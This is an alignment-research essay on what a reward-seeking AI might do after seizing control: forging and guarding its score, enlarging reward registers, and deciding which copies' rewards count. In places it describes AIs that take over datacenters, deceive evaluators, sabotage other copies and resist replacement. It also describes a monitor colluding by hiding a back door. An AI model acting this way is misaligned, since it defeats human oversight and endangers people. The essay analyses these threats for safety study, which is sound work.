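Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) explores this case through an imagined company, Magma, which uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research. The copies work so fast that people lose track of the details and reward them based on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. People can't give Alex the maximum reward every time, because training needs better work to score higher than worse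 work. Alex could give itself the maximum if it controlled the reward, so Cotra argues that it could eventually expect more reward from taking over than from continuing to please people.

When Magma catches Alex cheating, it retroactively gives the episode a large negative reward. Cotra doubts that this would teach Alex never to cheat. She thinks Alex would more likely learn to avoid cheating that people could plausibly discover and punish later, and to value the reward that remains after all revisions. A fast, decisive takeover would avoid the penalty because nobody could then revise the reward. If Alex cares about the number finally recorded for its episode, Cotra expects it to seize the datacenter, edit the number and defend the building against people who would change it to a very negative one.

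In the discussion below the report, Cotra says it would be natural for a company to correct rewards later, even when episodes last only an hour. Engineers could train immediately on their best guess at the right reward and revise it as they learned more, which would also make the model better at long-range planning. The researcher Carl Shulman warns that this practice removes a safety advantage of short-sighted AIs, because an AI with a brief task would have a reason to care who controlled its records years later. He adds that it might even worry that AIs that took over would lower its past scores if it hadn't helped them.

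Carlsmith similarly warns that editing rewards afterwards could inadvertently "extend the episode". If an AI wants its record never to change, he wouldn't call it a reward-on-the-episode seeker, though he considers it closely related.

Unlike an AI that wants the first score, this one still has to protect its score after forging a perfect result. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that survivors or a rival AI will reach the record and lower the score. The chance that nobody has lowered it after a century is only 37 percent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01 percent raises that chance to 99 percent, so the AI has a strong reason to gather resources and remove anyone who could edit the record.

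The AI may have an easier option, depending on what "final" means to it. If it wants the last number the record ever holds to be high, it could write a high number and then destroy every copy of the record. Nobody could revise the number after that, and the AI could stop. An AI that valued the counter itself, or wanted the score to remain on record, would lose what it wanted by doing this. Engineers correct records but seldom delete them, so training would give a model little experience of the difference between a number that can no longer change and one that still exists.

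A desire for the final score could also influence an AI long before any takeover. Companies may use one copy of a model to monitor another. If the monitor sees the other copy planting a back door in the company's software, reporting it earns a good score today. But if the attack eventually succeeds, the victorious AI could later give the monitor a far higher score for having kept quiet. Redwood Research notes that this would take very little of the victor's resources, and that the monitor might expect it without any message from the attacker. Redwood also thinks monitors may be too short-sighted to care. Deleting the monitor's transcripts would prevent anyone from retraining on them later, although a victorious AI might find other ways to reward the monitor.

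A monitor that wanted only the first score would normally ignore such an offer, because the training code would have computed that score long before the victor could deliver what it offered. Carlsmith mentions a speculative exception. The monitor might believe it is already in a simulation run by an AI that has won and that will score the current episode.

### If it wants the untampered score

An AI that wants the untampered score gains nothing by forging a score. If the date patch fails three tests, the AI has to fix the patch or special-case the dates. The grader doesn't have to be running if the AI can work out what the result would have been.

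Carlsmith describes a version of this goal in which a model trained in 2023 keeps wanting approval under the 2023 scoring process. Such an AI has less incentive to interfere with scoring, but he considers it less likely than one that cares about whatever process is in use. If the company changes its grader in 2024, a model that still follows the old standard scores lower, and training pushes it away from that goal. This argument applies only where the standards change. If the date-bug grader stayed the same throughout, training would not push a model away from valuing that particular grader.

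On a task with a modest maximum score, this AI might behave fairly well after takeover. Once its patch passed all ten tests, it could gain only by becoming more certain that the patch was good. Carlsmith observes that even the goal of solving one math problem could lead an intense enough optimizer to take over large amounts of computing power to check its answer. He contrasts an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with one that has to make between three and five by 5 pm. The second can get more than 99 percent of what it wants without seizing anything.

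In other tasks, real power would help the AI score well. Suppose the original grader measures how much money a company makes during the episode. The AI could take over banks and move real money to the company instead of falsifying the accounts. An untampered grader would give this a very high score unless it also penalized theft. So an AI that wants the untampered score may still have a reason to take over, even though it has no reason to attack the grader.

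Human graders raise a harder problem, because the AI has to decide what counts as tampering with them. Cotra imagines an AI taking its evaluators hostage, showing them fabricated records of its work, or altering their beliefs with drugs or brain surgery. Threats and surgery clearly interfere with the graders. False records interfere only if the AI counts the information that reaches the graders as part of the grading process. Carlsmith does count it, but admits the boundary is blurry. An AI that didn't count it could deceive its evaluators about everything and still believe it hadn't tampered with the grading.

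After takeover, the evaluators might also be dead, or so changed that their current opinions would no longer be decisive. The AI would then have to rely on its own estimate of what they would have said, with nobody left to correct it.

### If nobody is grading

Companies already run models on many tasks without scoring the results. Redwood Research thinks it is unclear what a reward-on-the-episode seeker does when it believes there is no reward for the current episode. It may act as though it were in training and do what would score well there. Some models might always do this, however strong the evidence that they are not in training. Others might give less weight to reward as they became more confident that nobody was training them, so that their behavior depended on their other motives.

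Carlsmith draws a related distinction between an AI that wants the reward it will actually receive and one that wants to do well on the condition that its episode is picked for grading. Suppose a company picks one episode in a hundred. The first AI can expect 0.007 from a patch worth 0.7 and 0.01 from a perfect one, so it would gain far more by getting its episode picked than by improving the patch. The second AI has no incentive to get its episode picked. After takeover, when nobody picks episodes, the first AI would have to restart the grading system to get reward, while the second might keep writing patches as if they would be graded.

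### Fitness-seekers

An AI might want something close to a high score without wanting the score itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) groups reward-on-the-episode seekers with other "fitness-seekers", AIs that want training and selection to keep them. It describes these goals as simple and says they would do well in training for much the same reasons as reward-seeking. It considers fitness-seekers safer in many ways than AIs that fake good behavior to gain power later, but still a substantial concern.

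One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high return for its current action and doesn't care about the episode's other actions. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so in training this AI behaves exactly like one that wants a high score for the episode. But a takeover requires many actions, and each early one risks detection for a reward that the AI will control only later. At that point, the AI could assign the reward to its later actions alone. Redwood Research doesn't find this obstacle very reassuring, because an AI in full control of the reward could also reward the earlier actions while giving up almost nothing.

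An influence-seeker wants to shape what the deployed AI does, and would give up reward to keep that influence. It should refuse an honest test that a reward-on-the-episode seeker would accept, because accepting would lead the developers to replace it. If it passes the developers' checks and they deploy it without further training, it has little more influence to gain in the near term. Redwood Research suggests that a small concern for longer-term influence might then weigh more in its decisions, and it might try to take control of the datacenter, the company or the world if it got the chance.

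After takeover, an AI that mainly wants a high score for its episode might still act on weaker desires. Suppose it also has a faint wish to see machines settle more of the universe. During the episode it would put forging the score first, but once the score was fixed, only the faint wish would be left to guide it. Redwood Research also doubts that reward-seeking goals would survive long reflection, partly because an AI with short-term goals has little reason to preserve them and partly because the idea of reward gives little guidance about what to do with the stars. An AI would therefore finish its episode and stop only if it wanted nothing else, even slightly, and never came to want anything else.

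## What would it do if a larger number were always better?

An AI that wants a full counter or a perfect score can get everything it wants. Suppose instead that the coding model always wants its number to be larger. A 32-bit counter has a highest value, but this model would treat that limit as a flaw in the counter and build a longer one.

### Each added bit doubles the number

An unsigned integer with n bits is at its highest when every bit is 1, which gives

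1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

Adding one bit to an n-bit unsigned integer raises its maximum from 2ⁿ − 1 to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, roughly doubling it. After a takeover, the coding model could treat the trainer's entire memory as a single integer. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, enough for a number with about 2.4 trillion decimal digits. A second terabyte would roughly square that number, and the model would have the same reason to add a third.

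Only physics limits how large a number the AI could store. The number of bits a physical system can register depends on its maximum entropy, a measure of how many distinct states it could be in. Lloyd uses this in *Computational capacity of the universe* to estimate that all the matter and energy in the observable universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity raises his estimate to about 10¹²⁰, though he cautions that an accurate figure requires a quantum theory of gravity. In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) calculate the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light sent today will never reach us. Their result converts to a similar limit, about 4.3 × 10¹²² bits.

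| Register | Bits | Highest number, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Standard counter | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| Long counter | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| All the world's computers in 2001, on a generous estimate | 10²¹ | 10^(3 × 10²⁰) |
| Matter and energy in the observable universe | 10⁹⁰ | 10^(3 × 10⁸⁹) |
| The same, with gravity | 10¹²⁰ | 10^(3 × 10¹¹⁹) |
| Cosmic event horizon | 4.3 × 10¹²² | 10^(1.3 × 10¹²²) |

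No AI could fill the larger registers. Lloyd gets 10⁹⁰ by assuming that all matter is converted to radiation and that every degree of freedom of every particle is used. Most of that matter is also out of reach. By Profumo and colleagues' figures, the region inside the event horizon has less than 5 percent of the volume of the observable universe. An AI that left Earth today at the speed of light could never reach the rest, and more matter becomes unreachable every day because the universe's expansion is accelerating.

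Within those limits, this AI has little use for matter except as memory. Each bit it uses for a factory, a guard or its own thinking, instead of for the register, halves the number it could have stored. Once it had gathered everything it could reach, it might even overwrite itself. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights occupies 16 trillion bits, and turning those bits into digits would double the number 16 trillion times. It would have a reason to keep some of its mind only if the register needed maintenance.

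### Who first described such an AI

The idea dates back to at least June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length treatment of how to make advanced AI benevolent, describes a mind with a "pleasure counter" that records how many goals it has achieved. The mind decides that its real goal is to raise this counter without limit, "gobbling whole solar systems to store larger and larger bignums". A bignum is an integer that takes up as much memory as it needs. Yudkowsky presents the example as what some unnamed objectors seem to have in mind, so he probably didn't originate it. It may have come from the mailing lists where, he says elsewhere in the book, he had been answering objections for years.

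Yudkowsky describes this mind to reject the reasoning behind it. The objectors held that any indicator of success must become more important to an AI than success itself. He replies that, by the same reasoning, a mind that swapped its goals for the counter should next swap the counter for its belief about the counter, and be content to think it was storing ever larger bignums. He adds, as Tomasik later did, that an AI judging plans by its present goals would avoid such a future.

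Both are good replies to the claim that every AI must end up this way, but they don't help if training has already produced an AI whose present goal is a larger number in the register. Such an AI would count a false belief about the register as a failure.

Omohundro (2009) comes close to the same scenario in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk. He describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its designers tell it to make the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. He later argues that AIs will seek space, time, matter and free energy because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them, but he doesn't combine the two points by having the robot gather matter to enlarge the register. In Bostrom's argument about an AI with a clamped signal, the AI gathers resources for a different reason, to keep a maximum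 it already has.

### Short names for large numbers

The argument for ever larger registers assumes that the AI reads its memory as a binary integer, but people rarely write very large numbers that way. The nine characters 10^10^123 take up 72 bits as ordinary text and stand for a 1 followed by 10¹²³ zeros, which is larger than any number in the table above.

Other notations can express much larger numbers. In the mathematician John Conway's chained-arrow notation, the eight symbols 3→3→65→2 represent a number larger than Graham's number, which comes from a problem in combinatorics. The observable universe is too small to hold the digits of Graham's number, even with one digit in about every 10⁻¹⁰⁴ cubic meters. Even the number of digits would be too long to write out in that space. If text like this counts, the coding model could record a larger number with eight symbols than by converting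 a galaxy into memory.

Writing "10^10^123" in the reward register counts as a huge reward only if the AI reads the register as text, but the training code reads it as a 32-bit floating-point number. If the model copied the first four characters into the place where the trainer stores the reward, the trainer would read them as roughly three billionths.

What the AI pursues depends on how it reads the digits in its memory. If it reads them as a binary integer, it wants as many bits as it can get. If it reads them as tally marks, each new bit adds only 1. In an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, the effect of an extra bit depends on where it is added. One more bit of exponent would square the maximum, from 3.4 × 10³⁸ to about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, while one more bit of fraction would barely change it.

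The AI would still want more memory if it used a more powerful notation, as long as that notation stayed fixed. Suppose it accepts any expression made of digits and ^ signs. It can write 9^9^9^9^9 with nine characters and 9^9^9^9^9^9 with eleven. Those two extra characters increase the number far more than two extra digits would increase a number written in binary.

Or suppose the AI accepts any computer program that prints a number and stops. The largest number that a program of a given length can print grows with the length faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the AI would still want memory to store longer programs. It would also have to prove that the programs it wanted to use would stop, because no general method can determine this for every program. It might therefore spend much of its computing power on mathematics.

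If the AI is free to choose how it reads the register, one bit can stand for an arbitrarily large number. The AI can decide that a 1 means Graham's number, and then that it means Graham's number plus one, without adding matter or changing the register. No reading is best, because another always gives a larger number. The AI might settle on one reading and guard its single bit, or it might revise the reading forever. It loses this freedom if a reading counts only once the AI has written it down. The language of the descriptions is then a fixed notation in which longer descriptions can specify larger numbers, so the AI wants more memory again.

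The argument that an AI would fill the universe with digits therefore assumes that a larger number is always better and that the AI can't change what the digits mean. Ordinary training would hardly ever test the second assumption, because it uses rewards like 0.7, which the AI would read the same way however it might read a register the size of a planet.

### What it would risk for ten more bits

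Suppose that the coding model reads its register as a binary integer and values the number in proportion to its size, so that twice the number is twice as good. Suppose also that it picks whatever has the highest expected value, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. It has a full register of n bits and an opportunity to gain ten more. If the attempt fails, it loses everything. With a probability p of success, the attempt is worth making when

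p × (2ⁿ⁺¹⁰ − 1) > 2ⁿ − 1

For any register of reasonable size, this means p > 1/1,024. The model would accept a 99.9 percent chance of losing everything to gain ten bits, which is less memory than two letters of text take up. For k more bits, the highest risk it would accept is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 50 percent for one bit and about 99.9999 percent for twenty.

Success wouldn't make it more careful, because the formula no longer depends on the size of the existing register. If it got ten such opportunities in a row, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, it would take them all, because each one multiplies the expected number by 1.024. Its expected number would rise by about 27 percent, but its chance of having anything left would be 1 in 10³⁰.

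An AI that controls the world doesn't need to gamble for ten more bits, since it can make another memory chip. The arithmetic matters when a safer plan ends with slightly less memory. Suppose a careful plan has a 99 percent chance of building a register of 10⁹⁰ bits, and a reckless plan has a 0.1 percent chance of building one that is ten bits longer. Ten extra bits multiply the largest number the register can hold by about 1,024, so the reckless plan has the higher expected value, by 1.024 to 0.99.

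This reasoning would also push the AI to attempt a takeover immediately instead of waiting for better odds. Each day of waiting puts some matter permanently out of reach, and that matter could hold far more than twenty bits. Twenty extra bits make the largest number the AI can store about a million times larger, so an AI that took the arithmetic literally would prefer a one-in-a-million attempt today to certain success tomorrow. It would be extremely dangerous if it succeeded, but it would probably fail early and where people could see it.

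The economist Robert Aumann thought that no reasonable person could have preferences like these. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes his argument, if there were no limit to how good an outcome could be, a large enough prize would justify giving up a long and happy life for any chance of winning it, however small, even if losing meant disaster. Aumann took this as a reason to think that human values have an upper limit, but it gives us no reason to think that an AI's values do.

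An AI that values the number of bits would be more cautious. Going from 32 bits to 42 is an improvement of less than a third, so it would accept at most a 10/42 chance of losing everything, or about 24 percent. With a billion bits, it would accept only a one in 100 million chance of losing everything to gain ten more. It becomes more careful as it gains bits, but it starts out nearly as reckless as the other AI. If it had a trillion bits on one computer and a takeover would give it 10²¹, it would attempt the takeover if the chance of success were better than one in a billion.

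Counting bits is almost the same as valuing the logarithm of the number, but the two differ when the AI loses everything. An AI with no register has zero bits, which is a poor but finite result, whereas the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) points out that, for this reason, a person with logarithmic utility would never risk bankruptcy. An AI that valued the logarithm would refuse any chance, however small, of its number falling to zero. Since almost anything it did would carry some such chance, it might have no acceptable options.

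The AI could also value larger numbers more, but with a ceiling on that value. For example, it could value a number x at x/(1 + x), which is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.99 when x is 99, and always below 1. The largest number an n-bit register can hold would then have a value of exactly 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. A full 32-bit counter is within about one part in 4 billion of the ceiling, so the AI would take almost no risk to lengthen it.

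| What the AI values | Highest risk for ten more bits, starting from 32 | Starting from a billion |
|---|---|---|
| The number | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The number of bits | 24% | 1 in 100 million |
| x/(1 + x) | About 1 in 4.3 billion | Practically none |

The AI with the ceiling still prefers more bits to fewer and would add them if doing so carried no risk. But it would care much more about protecting the bits it had, like an AI whose counter is full, because it is already close to the ceiling. If the rule were x/(10¹⁰⁰ + x), the ceiling would still be 1, but the value would grow almost in proportion to the number until the register was more than 300 bits long. With a 32-bit register, that AI would accept a 99.9 percent risk for ten more bits. Knowing that an AI's desire has an upper limit therefore reveals little about how it would gamble unless one also knows how close it is to that limit.

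### When the expected number has no value

All of these calculations assume that the expected value exists, but eighteenth-century mathematicians noticed that it might not. In their example, the St. Petersburg paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play.

The coding model could be offered the same game with memory as the prize. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the model gets a register of n bits, which can hold a number as large as 2ⁿ − 1. Each possible length then adds at least 1/2 to the expected number, and there are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected number is infinite. An AI that values the number would give up any register it had to play. But the expected number of bits is only 2, so an AI that values bits would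 rarely make that trade.

That AI is safe only from this version of the game. If the prize is a register of 2ⁿ bits, the expected number of bits is infinite too. Karl Menger raised the corresponding problem for logarithmic utility in 1934 and, according to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), concluded that an acceptable utility function must have an upper limit. The paper disputes this, because Menger ignored how much a player with logarithmic utility loses by paying nearly everything for a ticket. The paper's argument depends on an infinite penalty for bankruptcy, which an AI that simply counts its bits does not have.

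Nobody is likely to offer an AI a St. Petersburg game, but an AI that takes enough possibilities seriously faces something similar with every unfamiliar action. De Blanc (2007) proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. His agent has tried a finite number of inputs in an unknown environment, which turns each whole-number input into a whole-number output. The agent considers every computable function that fits the results and gives each a positive probability. These probabilities can shrink as the agent goes down its list of functions, but no faster than some computable rule. For the coding model, an input might be a command it has never run, and the output might be the number that ends up in its register.

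For a fixed untested input, let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs on the list gives. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function F always stayed above B, someone could write a program that finds its own position p on the list and outputs F(p). That program is one of the first p, so B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F stays above B.

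The probabilities shrink at a rate a computer could calculate, and the best outputs grow faster than that. For infinitely many hypotheses, the probability times the value is therefore at least 1, ignoring minus signs. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size has no finite total, so neither this untested input nor any other has a finite expected value. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected values only if it is bounded, meaning it has an upper and a lower limit. The function x/(1 + x) is bounded, but counting the number or counting bits is not.

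Like the objection from notation, the proof relies on the fact that short descriptions can specify enormous numbers. Even an AI that insists on reading its register in binary might consider the hypothesis that a certain command will somehow produce a register holding 3→3→65→2. This hypothesis is absurd but takes only a few words to state, so an AI that gives simpler hypotheses more probability can't make it improbable enough to offset the size of the number.

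If no register can exceed 4.3 × 10¹²² bits, the number has a limit and the sum converges, but only for an AI that is completely certain of that limit. De Blanc's agent isn't certain of anything that its finite evidence leaves open. The limit is uncertain because, as Profumo and colleagues note, their figure assumes a true cosmological constant, which would drive the expansion of the universe in the same way forever. If dark energy decays or changes instead, the event horizon might be infinitely large or might not exist.

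The theorem means that "maximize the expected number" doesn't single out an action, but a machine built around that instruction would still do something. A real model can't consider every computable function, so it might ignore very small probabilities and gamble as the table describes. It might also fixate on whichever remote possibility it happened to think of. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. Somebody could try this on the AI by promising it an unimaginably large register if it left humanity alone, but someone else could promise a larger one for doing the opposite.

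### How the standard theory avoids the problem

Researchers who study idealized reinforcement learners usually assume that rewards are limited. The best-known such learner is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumes that each reward lies between 0 and some fixed maximum, and even suggests that it could be a single bit. He also assumes that the agent looks only a finite number of steps ahead. The limit on rewards helps guarantee that the expected values exist.

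An AI would behave the same with a maximum reward of 1 or 3.4 × 10³⁸, as long as all its rewards kept the same proportions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses rewards from 0 to 1 and notes that rescaling them normally leaves the best policies unchanged. This kind of rescaling cannot fit an unlimited range between 0 and 1. The rule x/(1 + x) can, but it compresses large numbers much more than small ones, which changes the AI's attitude to risk.

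AIXI, then, would never build longer registers to hold larger rewards, because its designer fixes the range of rewards it can receive. According to *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), papers on AIXI also don't discuss how to represent rewards that are real numbers. But the fixed range is an assumption that makes the mathematics work, not a finding about what trained AIs want. Whether training would favor a desire for ever larger numbers is a separate question.

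Even when value has an upper limit, there may be no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward and gives an example in which an agent can claim a prize once, at any step t, and receives 1 − 1/t. The prize is always less than 1, but claiming it one step later is always better, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. The coding model would be in this position if it valued a number x at x/(1 + x), could add one bit to the number at each step, and had to stop adding bits before the number counted.

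To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. Roughly, a long enough opening stretch of the agent's history must determine the value of the whole history to any desired precision. A desire for the largest number that the register will ever hold doesn't meet this requirement, because a much larger number could always come later. Discounting later numbers could meet it, but only if the discount outpaced the growth of the register. If the register gains one bit per step, the largest number it can hold doubles each time, so a discount factor of 0.99 would have almost no effect, and the factor would have to be below one half.

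The other way to avoid the problem is to drop the rule that an agent must maximize expected value. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1970 proof that any utility function meeting the conditions of the expected utility theorem must be bounded. An AI that values numbers without limit would therefore have to violate at least one of those conditions, so it might as well follow another rule. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, defends one based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. Tarsney shows that, given enough background uncertainty about how much value the world contains, this rule can reproduce most of the sensible advice of expected value without requiring an agent to bet on tiny chances of extreme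 payoffs.

Considered by itself, a 0.1 percent chance of ten more bits neither dominates nor is dominated by a register that the AI is sure to keep, so an AI following this rule could accept or refuse the gamble. But a longer register at no added risk dominates a shorter one, so the AI would keep adding memory wherever it could do so safely.

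## Does it value one record of reward or every record of the kind?

If an AI always wants a larger number, it can keep lengthening a single register. An AI that is content once a 32-bit register holds the largest number it can store might still want a second register, if it values anything that counts as a reward register rather than one in particular.

People value some things as particular objects and others as examples of a kind. If you lose your grandmother's wedding ring, an identical ring from a shop is no consolation. A gold dealer doesn't care which coins are in the safe as long as there are plenty. A fan who wants the captain of the local team to play well is somewhere in between, because they will want the same of the next captain.

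The coding model could similarly value the specific chip that held its score for the date bug. It could instead value whichever register the trainer currently reads when updating the model's weights, or every register that holds a high reward.

### Whose reward, when many copies run at once?

"My reward" is ambiguous even before a takeover. Four copies of the model made the four attempts at the date bug, and the trainer combined their scores of 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3 into one change to the weights that all the copies share. The copy that scored 0.7 could regard its reward as that score, all four scores, or their mean.

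The difference matters when one copy can affect another. Suppose the copy that scored 0.7 could leave a working patch where the copy that scored 0.4 would find it and score 1.0 instead. A copy that values all the scores would do this because it raises the total from 2.4 to 3.0. But the mean also rises, from 0.6 to 0.75, so the helper's advantage falls from +0.1 to −0.05 and training discourages helping. If the same copy instead sabotaged the other three, reducing their scores to zero, its advantage would rise to +0.525. Redwood Research expects training to reinforce such sabotage if a model finds a way to do it.

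Redwood Research points out that work from many transcripts might determine a single reward shared by several copies of an AI. For example, ten copies might each write part of a program, and the trainers might score only the finished program.

The word "my" also affects whether copies would cooperate in a takeover. Identical copies that each want "my reward" have different goals, like two neighbors who each want their own house to be warm. Redwood Research contrasts such copies with the misaligned AI of classic accounts, whose copies all share one goal, and thinks the selfish copies might be less likely to collude. This reassurance doesn't apply to copies that value every record of high reward. They also want reward, but they would agree about what to do with the world.

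### If it values one chip

After takeover, an AI that values one particular chip would fill it and guard it. A backup could restore the number stored there after an error, but the AI wouldn't value the same number on another chip. If the chip has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. The AI could improve those odds by cooling and shielding it.

The AI would also have to decide how much the chip can be repaired and still count as the same chip. It presumably accepts new electrons, since refreshing the memory constantly replaces them. It might then accept a new transistor, and eventually a chip with no original parts. Accepting every small replacement would leave it valuing whatever occupies the chip's place, but if it accepts none, it will eventually lose the only thing it wants.

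The reward scores may not have stayed on a single chip that the model could learn to value. An operating system can move data to a different part of physical memory while the program keeps using the same address, so the address that held the scores could have referred to several different chips during one training run.

Otherwise it would behave like any AI guarding a full counter, with little use for the rest of the world except as protection.

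### If it values whichever register has the job

An AI that values whichever register the trainer reads can freely replace worn-out hardware. It can build a new datacenter, copy the weights and the training code, and let a new register take over. But it has the difficulty of deciding whether the new register does the same job as the old one.

The new trainer might store rewards as 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose largest finite value is 65,504. An AI that cares about the amount of reward would object to this limit, while one that only wants the register to be full would not. To protect its weights from the damage that enormous rewards can do, the AI might also set the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change, to zero. The trainer would still read the register, but the number would no longer affect the model. In ordinary training, reading the number and changing the model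 happen together, so the model would have had little reason to care about one and not the other.

If the AI values the reward recorded in whichever register the trainer reads, it is unclear which register counts once training stops. If none does, the AI has to keep a trainer running forever. If the last register the trainer read still counts, the AI can let training end. If the register that counts is the one the trainer would read if it restarted, the AI needs a working trainer but never has to run it.

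An AI with clear evidence that no reward exists might notice that its conclusion about what it wants will largely determine what happens to the world. Redwood Research suggests that the AI might then think hard about what to pursue, with unpredictable results.

Experience could help narrow what an AI values, but only if its weights are still being updated. In the comments on *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an AI that comes to want other red buttons pressed. It would find that pressing them brings no reward, and would soon learn that only the real one matters. But Byrnes points out that the AI chooses a plan using its present values, which adjust only after it has carried out the plan. An AI that dismantled the real button to build a million imitations would learn its mistake only after the real button was gone.

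The AI could also copy the entire training system, and the registers in the original and the copy would then qualify equally as the record of reward. If the AI counts both, it has a reason to build more copies.

### Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

The AI faces these questions because its goal refers to something in an old picture of the world that the world no longer fits. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc studies a closely related problem. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the things and states it recognizes. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and it can't plan until it reinterprets the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

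His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The coding model might similarly start out believing that there is one thing called "the reward", then learn that there are four scores, a log file and a memory address that can refer to different chips.

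De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The goal U gives a value to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state s of the new model into probabilities over the old states o. The value of a new state is then

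U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over all the old states

To find φ, he also constructs a map in the opposite direction. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and both models should predict the same observations. A computer search adjusts the two maps to minimize the total mismatch.

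He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end of the five-cell corridor with the same end of the four-cell one, and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, rather than in the fourth cell from the left, where it used to think the right end was.

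Under this formula, an AI that values reward can't value a new state more than the best state in its old picture of the world. The probabilities for each new state add up to 1, so U′(s) is a weighted average of the old values. Suppose the coding model's old picture contains one register, which is worth 1 when full, and the model then discovers that it could build a trillion. A trillion full registers would still be worth at most 1, so a goal that started with one register would not become a goal of filling the universe with them. But there is no particular reason to expect a trained AI to use this method.

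The method also doesn't suit an AI that values one particular chip. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. If the AI builds a second chip that behaves exactly like the first, the method gives it no basis for preferring the original.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes computationally intractable for large models. The search also found several local optima, meaning pairs of maps that no small change would improve, so an agent's new goal could depend on where its search started. Both models must use the same actions and observations, and he leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors, a problem an AI would face as soon as it rebuilt its own hardware.

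An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its own observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever physics it believes in. AIXI does this by maximizing the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever supplies it. The approach also doesn't answer the question about copies, since AIXI has one reward channel and the coding model's copies may have thousands.

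### If it values every full register

Suppose the AI counts each full register as 1 and adds them up. No register can be worth more than 1, but the AI can always build another. A terabyte of memory holds 250 billion 32-bit registers, and a second terabyte doubles the total, so the AI would never run out of uses for matter. It would gamble less wildly than an AI that wants a single enormous number. It would risk everything to double its memory only if the chance of success were better than even.

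What the AI built would depend on what it counted as a register of reward. If one bit set to 1 is enough, a terabyte holds 8 trillion registers. If a register counts only when a trainer uses it to update a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, each one needs two terabytes for the model alone, 500 billion times as much memory as a 32-bit number by itself. The AI would have a strong reason to build the smallest thing that qualified, perhaps a model with a single weight and a trainer that always gave it the maximum reward. Its training would have given it almost no evidence about whether such a setup qualifies.

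### The dispute about smiling faces

Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued about a similar case in the 2000s. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learned to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced their behavior. In a chapter for a book on global risks, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

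In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He said even simple neural networks can learn that distinction.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them to count. If an AI is trained with pictures of smiles as positive examples and pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones, a concept that covers only human smiles fits the examples. A concept that also covers molecular smiley faces fits them equally well, because none of the pictures show one. The AI could see the difference and still count both. He adds that the AI would also never have seen a tiny agent with its "happiness counter set to a googolplex". Such an agent is close to the one-weight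 model with full marks.

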